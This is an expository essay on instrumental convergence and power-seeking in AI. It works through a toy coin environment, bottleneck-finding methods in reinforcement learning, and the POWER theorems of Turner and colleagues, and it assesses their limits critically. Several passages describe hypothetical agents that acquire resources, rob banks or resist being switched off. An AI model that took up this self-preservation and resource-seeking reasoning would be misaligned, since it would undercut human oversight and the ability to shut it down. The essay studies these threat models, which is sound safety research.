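# Hub and bottleneck states, and whether money, compute and influence play their part

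## Environments as maps of states, and why different goals share means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means serve a wide range of goals, so many different agents would pursue them. For example, someone who has to get to a random point on Earth as quickly as possible will most likely start by driving to the nearest airport, and one can predict this without knowing where the point is. The prediction fails for the few points within driving distance, because going to the airport would be a detour. It also fails for a traveller who owns an aircraft that can take off from the back garden and land anywhere, because they don't need an airport.

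The idea matters in AI safety because money, computing power ("compute" for short) and influence over people may be useful for most goals, as the airport is useful for reaching most destinations. If so, we can predict that a capable artificial agent would seek them even if we don't know its goal. Writers on AI first made this argument in prose. Later mathematical versions base it on the structure of the environment, particularly on states that many routes pass through or branch out from.

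### The argument in prose

The resource part of the argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he named four basic resources: space, time, free energy and matter. Having more of them helps with almost any goal, so on this view AI systems of almost any design would try to get more, with no built-in reason to care whom they hurt in the process.

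The running example in Omohundro's 2013 lecture, *Rational agents have universal drives*, is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot needs compute to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it acquires the subgoals of getting more of both, although neither appears in its goal. Breaking into computers or robbing banks would then help it play better chess. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it also has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

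Money is not one of the four basic resources. It is useful in the chess example only because other people sell books and lessons. It differs from matter and energy because its use depends on what others will give in exchange for it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the claim in general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that certain instrumental values (things worth having for what they lead to) are convergent, meaning that attaining them raises the chance that an agent achieves its final goal (whatever it wants for its own sake) "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. Resource acquisition is one of the five he discusses, along with self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement and better technology. Bostrom is wary of the word "drive"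 because it suggests an inner urge. People with all sorts of goals file tax returns, though hardly anyone has an urge to, because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of most of those goals.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis claims that certain means are useful for many goals in many situations, and predicts that agents able to recognise this are likely to pursue them. Most of his qualifications concern the situations. Intelligence may be of little use to an agent that has reliable expert advice, or to a sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its brain after fixing itself to a suitable rock. An agent that lacks the technology to turn raw matter into anything useful may have little reason to gather more of it, and one that starts late among equally powerful competitors may find none left. Where technology is mature and acquiring resources takes almost no effort, even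 a very modest goal could keep an agent acquiring them. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, after making them, keeps using resources to check the count.

The phrase "a wide range" leaves unclear how many goals are meant, and out of how many. Counting them requires a precise enough description of the environment.

### A world with twelve states

An environment model is a list of states and actions with a rule for what follows each action. A state is one complete situation, as the model records it. The coin example, the toy environment used here, has twelve states.

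At the start the agent owns nothing and has two possible actions. It can take good A and keep it for ever, or it can spend one step earning a coin. It can then spend the coin on any one of nine other goods, B to J, which it also keeps for ever. This gives twelve states: the start, holding the coin, and owning each of the ten goods. On a map of these states, one arrow leads from the start to A and another leads to the coin, from which nine arrows lead to B to J. Each good has a single arrow that loops back to itself, because the agent can only stay there. States that an agent cannot leave are called terminal states.

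The usual formal version of such a map is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical introduction, defines the transition rule as assigning to each state and action a probability for every possible next state. In the coin example these probabilities are all 0 or 1, since work always earns the coin and buying with it always succeeds. If the job paid only four times out of five, working would lead to the coin with probability 0.8 and leave the agent at the start with probability 0.2. In both versions the rule depends only on the present state and the action, so whether the agent earned or stole its coin doesn't affect what follows, unless the model has a separate state for each case.

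A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's task as finding the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. Murphy starts from a more general case, in which the agent sees only partial observations and has to keep its own running picture of the world. In an MDP, by contrast, the agent observes the whole state. In the coin example, two choices at the start and nine plans for the coin give 18 policies that involve no randomness. These lead to only ten different courses of events, because an agent that takes A never uses its plan for the coin.

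So far the map contains no goals. A reward function adds one by giving each state a number. (The textbook definition attaches rewards to transitions between states, but numbers on states are enough here.) An agent that cares about good G and little else has a high number at G and low numbers elsewhere. An agent with a different goal has different numbers on the same map. Because the model separates the environment from the goal, one can hold the environment fixed, vary the goal, and see which actions stay optimal.

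Rewards arrive at every step without end, so the model adds them up using a discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each step counts relative to the one before. At a rate of 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half and one two steps away for a quarter. Suppose an agent assigns 0.6 to good A, 0.9 to good B, less than 0.9 to every other good, and nothing to the start or to the coin. Taking A brings 0.6 at every step from the next one on. Earning the coin and then taking B brings 0.9 at every step, but starts one step later. At a discount rate of 0.5, the totals are 0.6 for A and 0.45 for the coin and then B, so the agent takes A. At 0.9, they are 5.4 and 7.29, so it earns the coin. For this agent, the switch comes at a rate of two thirds, which is 0.6 divided by 0.9. As the rate approaches 1, a delay of one step stops mattering, and the agent heads for whichever good it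 ranks highest.

If ten agents have discount rates very close to 1 and each has a different favourite among the ten goods, nine of them start by earning the coin. The coin itself may be worth nothing to them, but their favourites all lie beyond it on the map. The tenth agent's favourite is A, so it is right to take A. If good A is replaced by "switched off", the same map illustrates the argument about shutdown. Nine of the ten agents would rather do something else, which requires staying on.

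The count assumes that favourites are spread evenly over the goods. If most agents want A, most agents take A, and the map alone cannot rule out such a population. The theorems on when most goals lead through the same state address how far this assumption can be loosened.

This argument also differs from Omohundro's. The coin matters because of what it gives access to, whereas for Omohundro, space, energy and matter matter largely because of their amount: more of them means more chess, or better chess. An environment model has no special place for amounts. If two loaves are better than one, the model must include "owns one loaf" and "owns two loaves" as different states, and the advantage of having more money is then that more states are within reach. Representing amounts this way often seems natural, but it is the modeller's choice.

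### Hubs and bottlenecks

In the example, the coin is a hub state, meaning that the agent can reach many different outcomes from it. It is also a bottleneck state for goods B to J, because every route from the start to any of them passes through it. A state is a bottleneck only relative to some set of outcomes, and the coin is not a bottleneck for good A.

Small changes to the map show that a state can be a hub or a bottleneck without being both. Suppose the agent can also grow good B in a garden that it can reach directly from the start. The coin still leads to nine goods, so it is as much of a hub as before, but agents that want B can now get it without the coin. If every good had a garden, the coin would still be a hub, but no agent would need it, and an agent that cared only about the goods would skip it because earning it takes a step. Now suppose instead that good J requires a licence,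 which the agent buys with its coin and can use for nothing else. The licence is a bottleneck for J but not a hub, and only agents that want J have a reason to get it.

Likewise, the airport is a hub because many flights leave it, but it is a bottleneck only for a traveller who has no other route.

Real air traffic shows the difference on a large scale. In *The world-wide air transportation network*, Guimerà, Mossa and colleagues used one week of passenger schedules from November 2000 to build a network of 3,883 cities, with 27,051 pairs linked by non-stop flights. For each city they counted the direct connections and the shortest routes between other cities that involve a change of planes there, a measure known as betweenness. When they shuffled the links at random, the best-connected cities were also the ones that most routes crossed. In the real network, the two rankings differ. The 25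 cities with the most connections are mostly in Western Europe and North America, whereas the 25 with the highest betweenness are spread over all the continents and include Anchorage and Port Moresby, which have few connections.

Alaska, for example, has many airports for its population, and most of them have flights only to other Alaskan airports. Flights to nearby northern Canada would make sense on distance alone, but political borders discourage them and there are none. A few airports, especially Anchorage, connect the rest to the continental United States, so a large share of the routes in and out of Alaska run through Anchorage even though it has few links of its own.

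High betweenness is a weaker condition than being a bottleneck, because it takes into account only the shortest routes. Anchorage, for example, is not quite the only way out of Alaska. Cities at the edge of the network come closer to being strict bottlenecks. The two cities farthest apart, Mount Pleasant in the Falkland Islands and Wasu in Papua New Guinea, are fifteen flights from each other. Only one sequence of eight flights connects Wasu to Port Moresby, and a traveller can skip none of the stops. Between Port Moresby and Punta Arenas in Chile, Guimerà and colleagues found hundreds of ways to make the trip in six flights. Some of the cities on these routes are far bigger hubs than anything near Wasu, but a traveller who misses one can usually go through another.

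### From the coin to money, compute and influence

Whether money, compute and influence have this structure depends on which outcomes each one leads to, how many of those outcomes an agent could reach some other way, and how hard each is to acquire. The coin example has the structure by stipulation, since the coin buys all nine goods, the seller never refuses, no other buyer competes for them, and there is no garden. Real money buys only what somebody is willing to sell. The chess robot can hire a tutor only where tutors take payment, and banknotes would be useless to someone living alone light years from the nearest shop. Compute resembles money in that an agent can sell it, but the agent also needs it for the reasoning that finds its routes in the first place. Influence lasts only as long as other people go along with it.

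The other difficulty is that the answer can depend on which situations the model treats as one state, even when what the agent can physically do stays the same. If the model merges goods B to J into a single state, "owns something bought", the coin leads to one outcome instead of nine, and two agents with different favourites split evenly between A and the coin. If the model instead keeps those goods separate and divides good A into ten colours, each a state the agent can choose directly from the start, the agent can reach ten of the nineteen outcomes, now a majority, without the coin.

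Modellers often make choices like this, usually for good reasons. Guimerà and colleagues treated Newark, JFK and La Guardia as one place, New York City. That suits a study of how the world's cities connect, but it would be useless to a passenger who lands at one of the three and has a connecting flight from another. Anchorage is a hub on a map of Alaska but not on a map of the world. For airports, the purpose of the study determines which map to use. We have to argue about what most goals have in common without knowing the goals, so it is much less clear how to choose the map.

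## What makes a state a hub or a bottleneck, and how each is measured

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, were looking for bottleneck states well before anyone used them to argue about power. A program that has no information about its surroundings starts by moving at random, and in a building with several rooms it can take thousands of steps to reach the doorway that leads to the reward. If it could identify the doorway and practise getting there, the rest of the search would be much shorter.

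A program can store such a skill as an "option": a set of states in which the skill may begin, a rule for acting while it runs, and a condition for stopping. The program then chooses among options and single actions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of this research, gives as examples of bottlenecks the doorway between two rooms and a key in a video game that unlocks further levels. Bottlenecks depend on how states connect, not on where the rewards are, so one skill can serve many tasks. Getting to the doorway helps wherever in the next room the goal lies, which is a small-scale case of instrumental convergence.

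### Three ways to find a doorway

In 2001 Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto proposed comparing a program's successful runs with its failed ones. A good subgoal should turn up in the successes and not in the failures. *Discovering Temporal Structure* writes the score, called diverse density, as

DD(s) = product of P(s) over the successful runs × product of 1 − P(s) over the failed runs

where P(s) is the share of a run's steps spent in state s. In the coin example, suppose that success means owning any of the nine goods the coin can buy. The coin then gets the highest score, because it occurs in every success and in no failure. If only good G counts as success, every run in which the program buys something else lowers the coin's score, so being a hub works against it. Martin Stolle and Doina Precup got round this in 2002 by looking for states that a program visits repeatedly while solving many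 different tasks. That is closer to what instrumental convergence means, but the program has to solve all those tasks first.

*Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) uses the map instead. The program draws an arrow for every transition it has observed and gives it a capacity equal to the share of visits to the first state that continued to the second. It picks a source and a target and computes the minimum cut, which is the set of arrows with the smallest total capacity whose removal leaves no route from source to target. A doorway between large rooms shows up because few arrows cross it. To exclude trivial cuts, the program multiplies the numbers of states on the two sides, divides by the number of arrows cut, and keeps the cut only if the result is above a threshold. The states at the far end of the cut arrows become subgoals, and the program practises reaching them for an artificial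 reward.

In a two-room maze, this improved performance noticeably within two or three episodes (trips to the goal), compared with about 25 for McGovern and Barto's method. Performance was close to optimal within 20 to 30 episodes. After 25 episodes, an ordinary learner without subgoals still spent most of its effort in the first room. Menache and colleagues also tried a version that keeps dividing the map into smaller pieces. In a six-room maze, this version found its first doorway halfway through the first episode on average.

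The minimum-cut method works better on room layouts than on problems like the coin example. Suppose a program has been acting at random in that example and looks for the minimum cut between the start and good G. Half of its visits to the start continue to the coin, but only a ninth of its visits to the coin continue to G. The minimum cut is therefore the arrow into G, and the program picks G itself as the subgoal. That cut has a quality score of 11, with eleven states on one side, one on the other and one arrow between them. The cut just before the coin would have scored 20, but the program doesn't choose it because it isn't the minimum cut.

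Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, argued that a doorway is useful because it lies between many pairs of places, and that cutting a map into dense regions captures this only indirectly. They scored states by betweenness, the measure that Guimerà and colleagues applied to airports, and added weights:

b(v) = sum over all pairs (s, t) of w(s, t) × σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t)

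Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes from s to t, and σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v. The weight w(s, t) lets some pairs count for more than others. In noughts and crosses, for instance, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to routes that end in a win and 0 to the rest. The highest-scoring position let the player set up a fork (two threats at once) in two different ways. Şimşek and Barto use as subgoals the states that score at least as high as all their neighbours.

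The researchers tested these subgoals by giving programs 100 tasks with randomly chosen goals in each of three environments. Programs with the betweenness subgoals learned much faster than programs that had only single actions. The same number of randomly chosen subgoals sometimes helped too, but far less, so having extra skills does not fully explain the gain.

In the two-room grid, betweenness is highest at the squares on either side of the doorway. They score slightly higher than the doorway itself because they also lie on routes within their own rooms. Another grid had no walls, but the penalty for crossing a dark square was a hundred times that for crossing a light one. Betweenness there peaked at the low-penalty gaps between the dark areas. Methods based on cuts miss such gaps because every square still connects to its neighbours. An agent can always avoid the gaps by accepting a higher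 penalty, so they are bottlenecks only for agents that try to keep the penalty low.

Calculating betweenness exactly requires the whole map, which no one has for a large environment. *Discovering Temporal Structure* reports that researchers now often train neural networks to approximate the map's large-scale shape without building the map itself. The paper also says that, with few exceptions, it is not well understood how aiming for bottlenecks contributes to wider objectives such as earning more reward.

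Recent work has found problems with how states are defined. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports a test of an older graph-based method on a map with one bottleneck. The method found the bottleneck easily with one agent, with lower confidence with two, and not at all with three. This is probably because each state then records the positions of all the agents, so a single doorway corresponds to many states. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) criticises most current methods for using complete states as goals. If a robot learns to grab a cup from a cluttered table this way, its subgoal includes the position of every object on the table, so it needs a new skill whenever the clutter changes. The paper proposes learning which features matter for each subgoal and ignoring the rest.

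### A strict definition

A state can score high on any of these measures even if some routes avoid it. In a maze with two passages, for example, Q-Cut identifies both, although an agent needs only one of them.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the main mathematical treatment of power-seeking, mentions Q-Cut as a precursor that finds "convergently instrumental bottleneck states". The December 2020 version defines a bottleneck strictly. Starting from state s, a state s′ is a bottleneck for a set X of states via an action a if the agent can reach the states in X with positive probability, but only by taking a, or an equivalent action, at s′.

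The starting point matters because an agent that begins elsewhere may not need to pass through s′. The set X matters because, as noted earlier, the coin is a bottleneck for good G but not for good A. Without the phrase "with positive probability", every state would be a bottleneck for things the agent can never reach. The phrase also covers routes that only sometimes succeed, so the coin is as much of a bottleneck if the job pays only four times out of five.

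"Only" covers every route, however long. The definition includes an action because reaching s′ isn't enough. An agent that wants G must still buy it once it holds the coin, so the coin is a bottleneck for G via that purchase, and for each of the other eight goods via a different one. Two actions are equivalent at a state if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Without the clause about equivalent actions, the coin would stop being a bottleneck for G if the shop added a second button that also buys G.

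The start is also a bottleneck for the coin and the goods beyond it, ten states in all, via the action "work", because every route to them requires working at the start. Being a bottleneck therefore doesn't set a state apart much. It means that certain outcomes depend on the state, but there may be few of them, and people may not want them.

### Degree, betweenness, empowerment and POWER

Hubs are a matter of how much an agent can still do, and there are several ways to put a number on that. The simplest is degree, the number of arrows at a state. For an agent choosing what to do next, the arrows leading out are the ones that count:

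degree(s) = number of states the agent can reach from s in one step

Empowerment comes from information theory. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. One can think of the environment as a telephone line: the agent sends a message by choosing actions, and reads it off the state in which it ends up. Over n steps,

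E(s, n) = maximum of I(actions 1 to n ; state after n steps)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions would add to one's knowledge of the final state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. Those random choices serve only to calculate the score, and an agent that seeks empowerment does not have to behave that way. If nothing is left to chance and the sensors show the whole state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states in which the agent could be after exactly n steps. If every action leads to the same result, it is zero. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) sums it up as essentially a count of the different next states.

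POWER brings in goals. Turner and colleagues start from an idea in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a range of goals by a probability distribution over reward functions and take the average of how well an optimal agent would do:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s, γ) is the discounted total reward an optimal agent collects from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite, since the totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

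For the coin example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent holding the coin buys the good it ranks highest, worth M per step. Its discounted rewards from the next step on are γM + γ²M + γ³M + … = γM/(1 − γ). The factor in front cancels everything except M, so the coin's POWER is the average value of M. The highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so with nine goods the coin's POWER is 9/10 at any discount rate. At good A the agent has no choices left, so POWER is 1/2. At the start, an agent with a discount rate near 1 gets the best of all ten goods, which averages 10/11.

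| | Start | Holding the coin | Owning good A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows out | 2 | 9 | 1 (the loop) |
| Betweenness, all weights 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Empowerment over one step | 1 bit | 3.17 bits | 0 |
| Empowerment over two steps | 3.32 bits | 3.17 bits | 0 |
| POWER, discount rate near 1 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.500 |

The coin has a betweenness of 9 because nine of the ten routes from the start to a final good pass through it. Two-step empowerment and POWER rank the states in the same order because, with these rewards and a patient agent, POWER depends only on how many final goods are within reach. POWER levels off quickly. Going from one good to nine raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, and it cannot exceed 1, while empowerment keeps growing by one bit each time the number of goods doubles.

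Earning the coin lowers the agent's POWER from 10/11 to 9/10, because the agent gives up good A. Working still seeks more POWER than taking A, because Turner and colleagues define power-seeking as a comparison between actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Working leads to a POWER of 0.9, and taking A leads to 0.5.

### What changes when the map changes

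The table below gives the coin's scores on six versions of the map. The first column of numbers shows how many goods the agent can't get without the coin, which is the everyday sense of a bottleneck. POWER is again calculated for a discount rate near 1.

| Version of the map | Goods that require the coin | Arrows out | Betweenness | Two-step empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3.17 | 0.9 |
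| The agent can grow B to J in gardens next to the start | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3.17 | 0.9 |
| A slower, three-step route also leads to B to J | 0 | 9 | 9 | 3.17 | 0.9 |
| A voucher, as quick to earn, buys the same goods | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 3.17 | 0.9 |
| The seller ignores requests and hands over B to J at random | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goods B to I spoil after one step and leave the agent with J | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |

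Gardens, slow routes and vouchers don't change the coin's POWER or empowerment, because both depend only on what an agent can reach from a state. The coin can therefore have a POWER of 0.9 even if the agent never needed it. Betweenness changes only if another route is at least as short as the one through the coin. The slow route leaves it at 9, although nobody strictly needs the coin any more. The voucher lowers it to 4.5, because half of the shortest routes to each good now avoid the coin.

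The last two rows show the reverse. Degree and betweenness stay at 9 when the agent has lost all control over what it ends up with, but POWER and empowerment fall to their minimums. The licence for good J also has a POWER of 1/2 and an empowerment of zero, although everyone who wants J has to get it.

To tell whether agents with different goals would head for a state, we therefore need both a measure of hubs, such as POWER, and a test for bottlenecks.

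### The case against centrality and empowerment

In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues reject graph theory's centrality measures as measures of power. They object that degree, which counts a state's arrows, ignores everything beyond the next step. The coin example supports their objection, because the start has two arrows and the coin has nine, yet the start gives access to everything the coin does and also to good A.

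They also criticize closeness, which scores a state by how short the distances from it to other states are. They object that closeness does not measure control, because an agent may be able to visit a state without being able to stay there. For example, when the goods spoil, all nine are still one step from the coin, so the coin's closeness is unchanged, but a patient agent ends up with J whatever it buys.

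The appendix calls every centrality measure unsuitable but gives reasons against only these two. Betweenness is also unsuitable for measuring power, for a different reason. The start has a betweenness of zero because no arrow leads into it, even though no other state on the map offers more choice. Şimşek and Barto proposed betweenness as a way to find good subgoals, not as a measure of power.

Empowerment is a more serious rival, but Turner and colleagues raise several objections to it, including that the number of steps is an arbitrary choice. On the coin map, the coin has higher empowerment than the start over one step but lower empowerment over two.

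But POWER has a similar reversal. At a discount rate of 0.9, the start's POWER is 0.87, below the coin's 0.9, because the agent still needs a step to earn the coin. The start overtakes the coin only at a rate of about 0.975. Turner and colleagues can reply that the discount rate is a fact about the agent, whereas whoever does the measuring chooses the number of steps. That is an advantage if one knows the agent's discount rate, but for an unknown future agent both numbers are guesses.

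Letting the number of steps grow without limit doesn't avoid the choice either, because empowerment may never settle on one value. Imagine someone who can walk from home to any of four shops but must always go straight home again. Their empowerment at home is two bits for an odd number of steps, because they could end up at any of the four shops, and zero for an even number, because they can only end up at home. With a discount rate near 1, POWER at home is a steady 0.65, the average of 0.8 for the best of the four shops and 0.5 for home.

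The remaining objection is that empowerment misses choices made along the way. Suppose a traveller picks one of two trains and then stays for good in one of two hotels. In a package deal each train comes with its own hotel, while an independent traveller can combine any train with any hotel. The independent traveller has more choice, yet empowerment is one bit in both cases after the first step and after every later step. At a discount rate of 0.5, POWER is 0.67 for the independent traveller and 0.62 for the package. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to very patient agents, because as the discount rate approaches 1, the train ride stops mattering and POWER approaches 2/3 for both travellers.

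A later version of the paper concedes that one could repair empowerment by measuring the agent's influence over the whole course of events, not just the final state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) takes a similar approach for a human who shares an environment with a robot, using a version of empowerment that covers the full sequence of states and lets the human respond to what has happened so far. By this measure, the independent traveller has two bits of empowerment, because four trips are possible, and the package tourist has one. The information needed to single out one goal among N is also measured in bits, and equals log2 N. In the coin example, singling out one of ten goods takes 3.32 bits, which equals the start's empowerment over two steps. The coin has less empowerment because good A is no longer available.

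The repair creates a new problem because it gives credit for waiting. If the agent could wait at the start as long as it liked, it could produce 93 different histories over ten steps, or 6.5 bits. Most of them differ only in when the agent stops waiting, and it could still end up in only twelve different states, or 3.6 bits. POWER is less affected, since a patient agent gains nothing by waiting before buying the same good. Waiting adds only the option of staying at the start forever, which raises the start's POWER from 10/11 to 11/12.

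Unlike empowerment, POWER requires an assumption about how reward functions are distributed. If every agent wants only good A, then A and the start have a POWER of 1 and the coin has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, and say that a distribution that rewards only being switched off gives the switched-off state the highest POWER. The coin's POWER of 9/10 therefore depends on the assumption that goals are spread evenly over the goods.

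All of these measures also count options that the agent could never find. Turner and colleagues point out that some choice of numbers would win any reader the lottery, but it would be strange to say that readers have the power to win it. They describe an environment with two rooms and an enormous number of actions (a one followed by ten billion zeros). In the first room, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. The second room leads to three outcomes, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. With a discount rate near 1, POWER is 2/3 in the first room and 3/4 in the second. An agent that learns by trial and error will practically never discover the two rare actions, so it is better off in the first room.

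They therefore suggest a variant that averages over what the agent would achieve with the best policies it knows, rather than the best possible ones. On this variant, an agent can gain power by learning about its environment while staying in the same state. In the coin example, a new agent that would spend the coin on a random good has a POWER of 1/2 when it holds the coin, the same as when it owns good A.

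## When most goals lead through the same state

POWER measures how well agents with different goals could do from a state, but not whether they would go there. For that we need the optimality probability, which is the share of reward functions for which an action is best. We can calculate it in a few lines for the coin example.

### Counting final states

Suppose again that each state's reward is an independent random draw from one distribution, and that exact ties practically never happen. An agent that takes good A collects A's reward, r, at every step from the next one on. An agent that works collects the coin's own reward, c, for one step, and then M, the highest reward among goods B to J, at every later step. After multiplying both totals by (1 − γ)/γ, as in the definition of POWER, we only have to compare two numbers:

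value of taking A = r

value of working = (1 − γ)c + γM

As γ approaches 1, the coin's own reward loses its weight, and the agent works whenever M is greater than r. The ten goods have ten draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest. Nine of them lie beyond the coin, so 9/10 of goals favour earning it. The shape of the distribution makes no difference. In general, for a very patient agent:

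share of goals that end in a set of final states = final states in the set / all final states within reach

At lower discount rates, the shape matters. If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the share of goals that favour working is 0.5 + 0.4γ. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the coin's reward with A's, and either is equally likely to be higher. At a discount rate of 0.5 the share is 70%, and at 0.9 it is 86%.

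Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, the first version of their paper, proved the counting rule for maps on which the agent always ends up staying in one state. Their example, from a standard AI textbook, is a grid of eleven squares, and the agent can stay on any of them. In the textbook's task the agent earns its reward at square 3, and the best policy avoids square 2. The counting rule shows that most other goals also favour avoiding square 2. It is the best place to be for only one reward function in eleven, so 10/11 of them have patient optimal policies that avoid it.

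If square 2 stands for being switched off, 10/11 of patient agents would avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues add that if the agent will be forced into square 2 unless it acts to prevent this, the same 10/11 will do so, however complicated the preventive action is. This is correct in the limit of perfect patience, where any finite effort is negligible. A given agent's choice depends on how much effort is needed and how patient the agent is. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a per cent of an immediate one, so few such agents would take fifty unrewarding steps to stay switched on. The fraction 10/11 also depends on how the modeller has grouped the states, since it assumes that shutdown is one state among eleven.

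### More options at every discount rate

Theorem 6.6 in the December 2020 version of the paper also holds for impatient agents, but it requires the two sides of the choice to match much more closely.

The theorem compares two actions, a and b, at some state that the agent can reach. It has two conditions:

- The state is a strict bottleneck for everything that lies beyond a, via a, and for everything that lies beyond b, via b.
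- One can relabel the states beyond the two actions so that every useful course of events after b becomes a possible course of events after a, step for step. (A course of events is useful if it is strictly the best one for some goal.)

Then, if rewards are independent and identically distributed, a is optimal for at least as many goals as b at every discount rate, and it leads on average to at least as much POWER. If some useful course of events after a is left unmatched, a is optimal for more goals than b and leads on average to more POWER at every discount rate between 0 and 1.

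The coin example narrowly fails the matching condition, because the agent reaches its final state in one step if it takes A but in two if it takes the coin and buys a good. The example meets the condition if the agent must spend a step in a queue before it gets A. Swapping the queue with the coin, and A with B, then turns "start, queue, A for ever" into "start, coin, B for ever" and leaves goods C to J unmatched. So at every discount rate, more goals favour working than queueing.

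The proof pairs each goal for which queueing is best with a goal for which working is best. The second goal is made by swapping the first goal's reward for the queue with its reward for the coin, and its reward for A with its reward for B. Earning the coin and buying B is then worth as much as queueing for A was under the first goal, so working is best. Different goals get different partners, and because the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, each partner is just as likely as the original. Queueing therefore can't be best for a larger share of goals than working. The remaining goods, C to J, make working best for some additional goals that have no queueing partner.

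Without the bottleneck condition, a third action could break the pairing. If the agent could get B some other way, the partner goal might favour that over the coin.

The condition was stricter than necessary. If working and queueing can both end in the same breakdown, the theorem doesn't apply, even though the breakdown gives no reason to prefer queueing. The 2020 version includes a map with this problem and conjectures that the result still holds there. The final version's condition allows such shared outcomes.

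### What "most" means in the final version

It is a strong assumption that rewards are independent. For example, someone who likes one kind of bread probably likes other kinds too. In 2019 Turner and colleagues wrote that without this assumption they "could not prove much of interest", because a tailored reward distribution could make any set of states attractive to most agents.

The final version, which Turner and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, replaces random goals with rearranged ones. They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its numbers over the states. Mathematicians call the resulting set of reward functions the orbit of the original.

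Take an agent that assigns 1 to good A and 0 to everything else. Its orbit has twelve members, each of which wants just one of the twelve states. If the agents are very patient, ten of them work, nine to earn the coin that buys what they want and one because it wants the coin itself. The agent that wants A takes it instead of working. The last agent wants only to be at the start, so it is indifferent because both actions lead away from there. A population could still consist entirely of agents that want only A, but most of the other members of the orbit favor working.

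If the reward function has twelve different numbers, they can be rearranged in 479,001,600 ways. A has the highest number of the ten goods in exactly a tenth of these rearrangements, so nine tenths favour working when γ is close enough to 1. The 9/10 no longer depends on any assumption about how goals are distributed, but it is now a fraction of rearrangements instead of a probability.

The formal definition is weaker than the word "most" suggests. Most reward functions favour a over b if, in every orbit,

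number of members that strictly favour a ≥ number of members that strictly favour b

An even split satisfies this, and so does an orbit in which no agent has a preference. For example, an agent that likes all twelve states equally is the only member of its orbit, and the vote is zero to zero. The stronger form of the theorems adds that a gets strictly more votes than b in at least one orbit.

The definition also compares only two actions at a time. In one of the paper's earlier examples, an action is optimal for 2/5 of goals and beats each alternative, yet for most goals some other action is better. The majority can also change from one comparison to the next. If most members of an orbit get more POWER from the second of three states than from the first, and most get more from the third than from the second, both may be true of only a few members.

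Most important, the count gives every rearrangement the same weight. In a footnote, Turner and colleagues say that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Designers don't choose a reward function and then shuffle it. Rearranging "own good G" gives an equally simple goal, but almost every way of reassigning a cleaning robot's rewards among all possible conditions of a house gives a goal nobody would think of. Turner and colleagues reply that designers try to specify good rewards, but may find it hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about designers that the theorems don't establish. A later critique, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), also takes "most" to mean most ways of rearranging the rewards.

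### Three results and their conditions

Proposition 6.9 is the successor of theorem 6.6. It keeps the matching requirement: a relabelling that swaps states in pairs must turn every course of events after b into one that is possible after a. It then draws two conclusions, each with a condition of its own, and both hold at every discount rate:

- For most reward distributions, a leads to at least as much POWER as b, provided that the agent can't return to the choice after taking b.
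- Most reward functions favour a over b, provided that a and b (or equivalent actions) are the only ways to reach anything that lies beyond either of them.

The coin example with the queue meets both conditions. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce what the robot can still do, which suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid doing so.

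Theorem 6.13 doesn't require step-for-step matching, so it applies to many more maps, but it covers only agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future. Finite delays don't affect that average, which depends on the agent's long-run pattern, meaning the share of time it ends up spending in each state. Given two sets of these patterns, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set if it contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one and no other useful pattern shares a state with either. The original coin example qualifies without any queue, because "B for ever" is a relabelled copy of "A for ever".

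Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where the agent could stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever in another state, then under most reward functions it does better to end up somewhere other than the first state. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays on the "game over" screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Escaping is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

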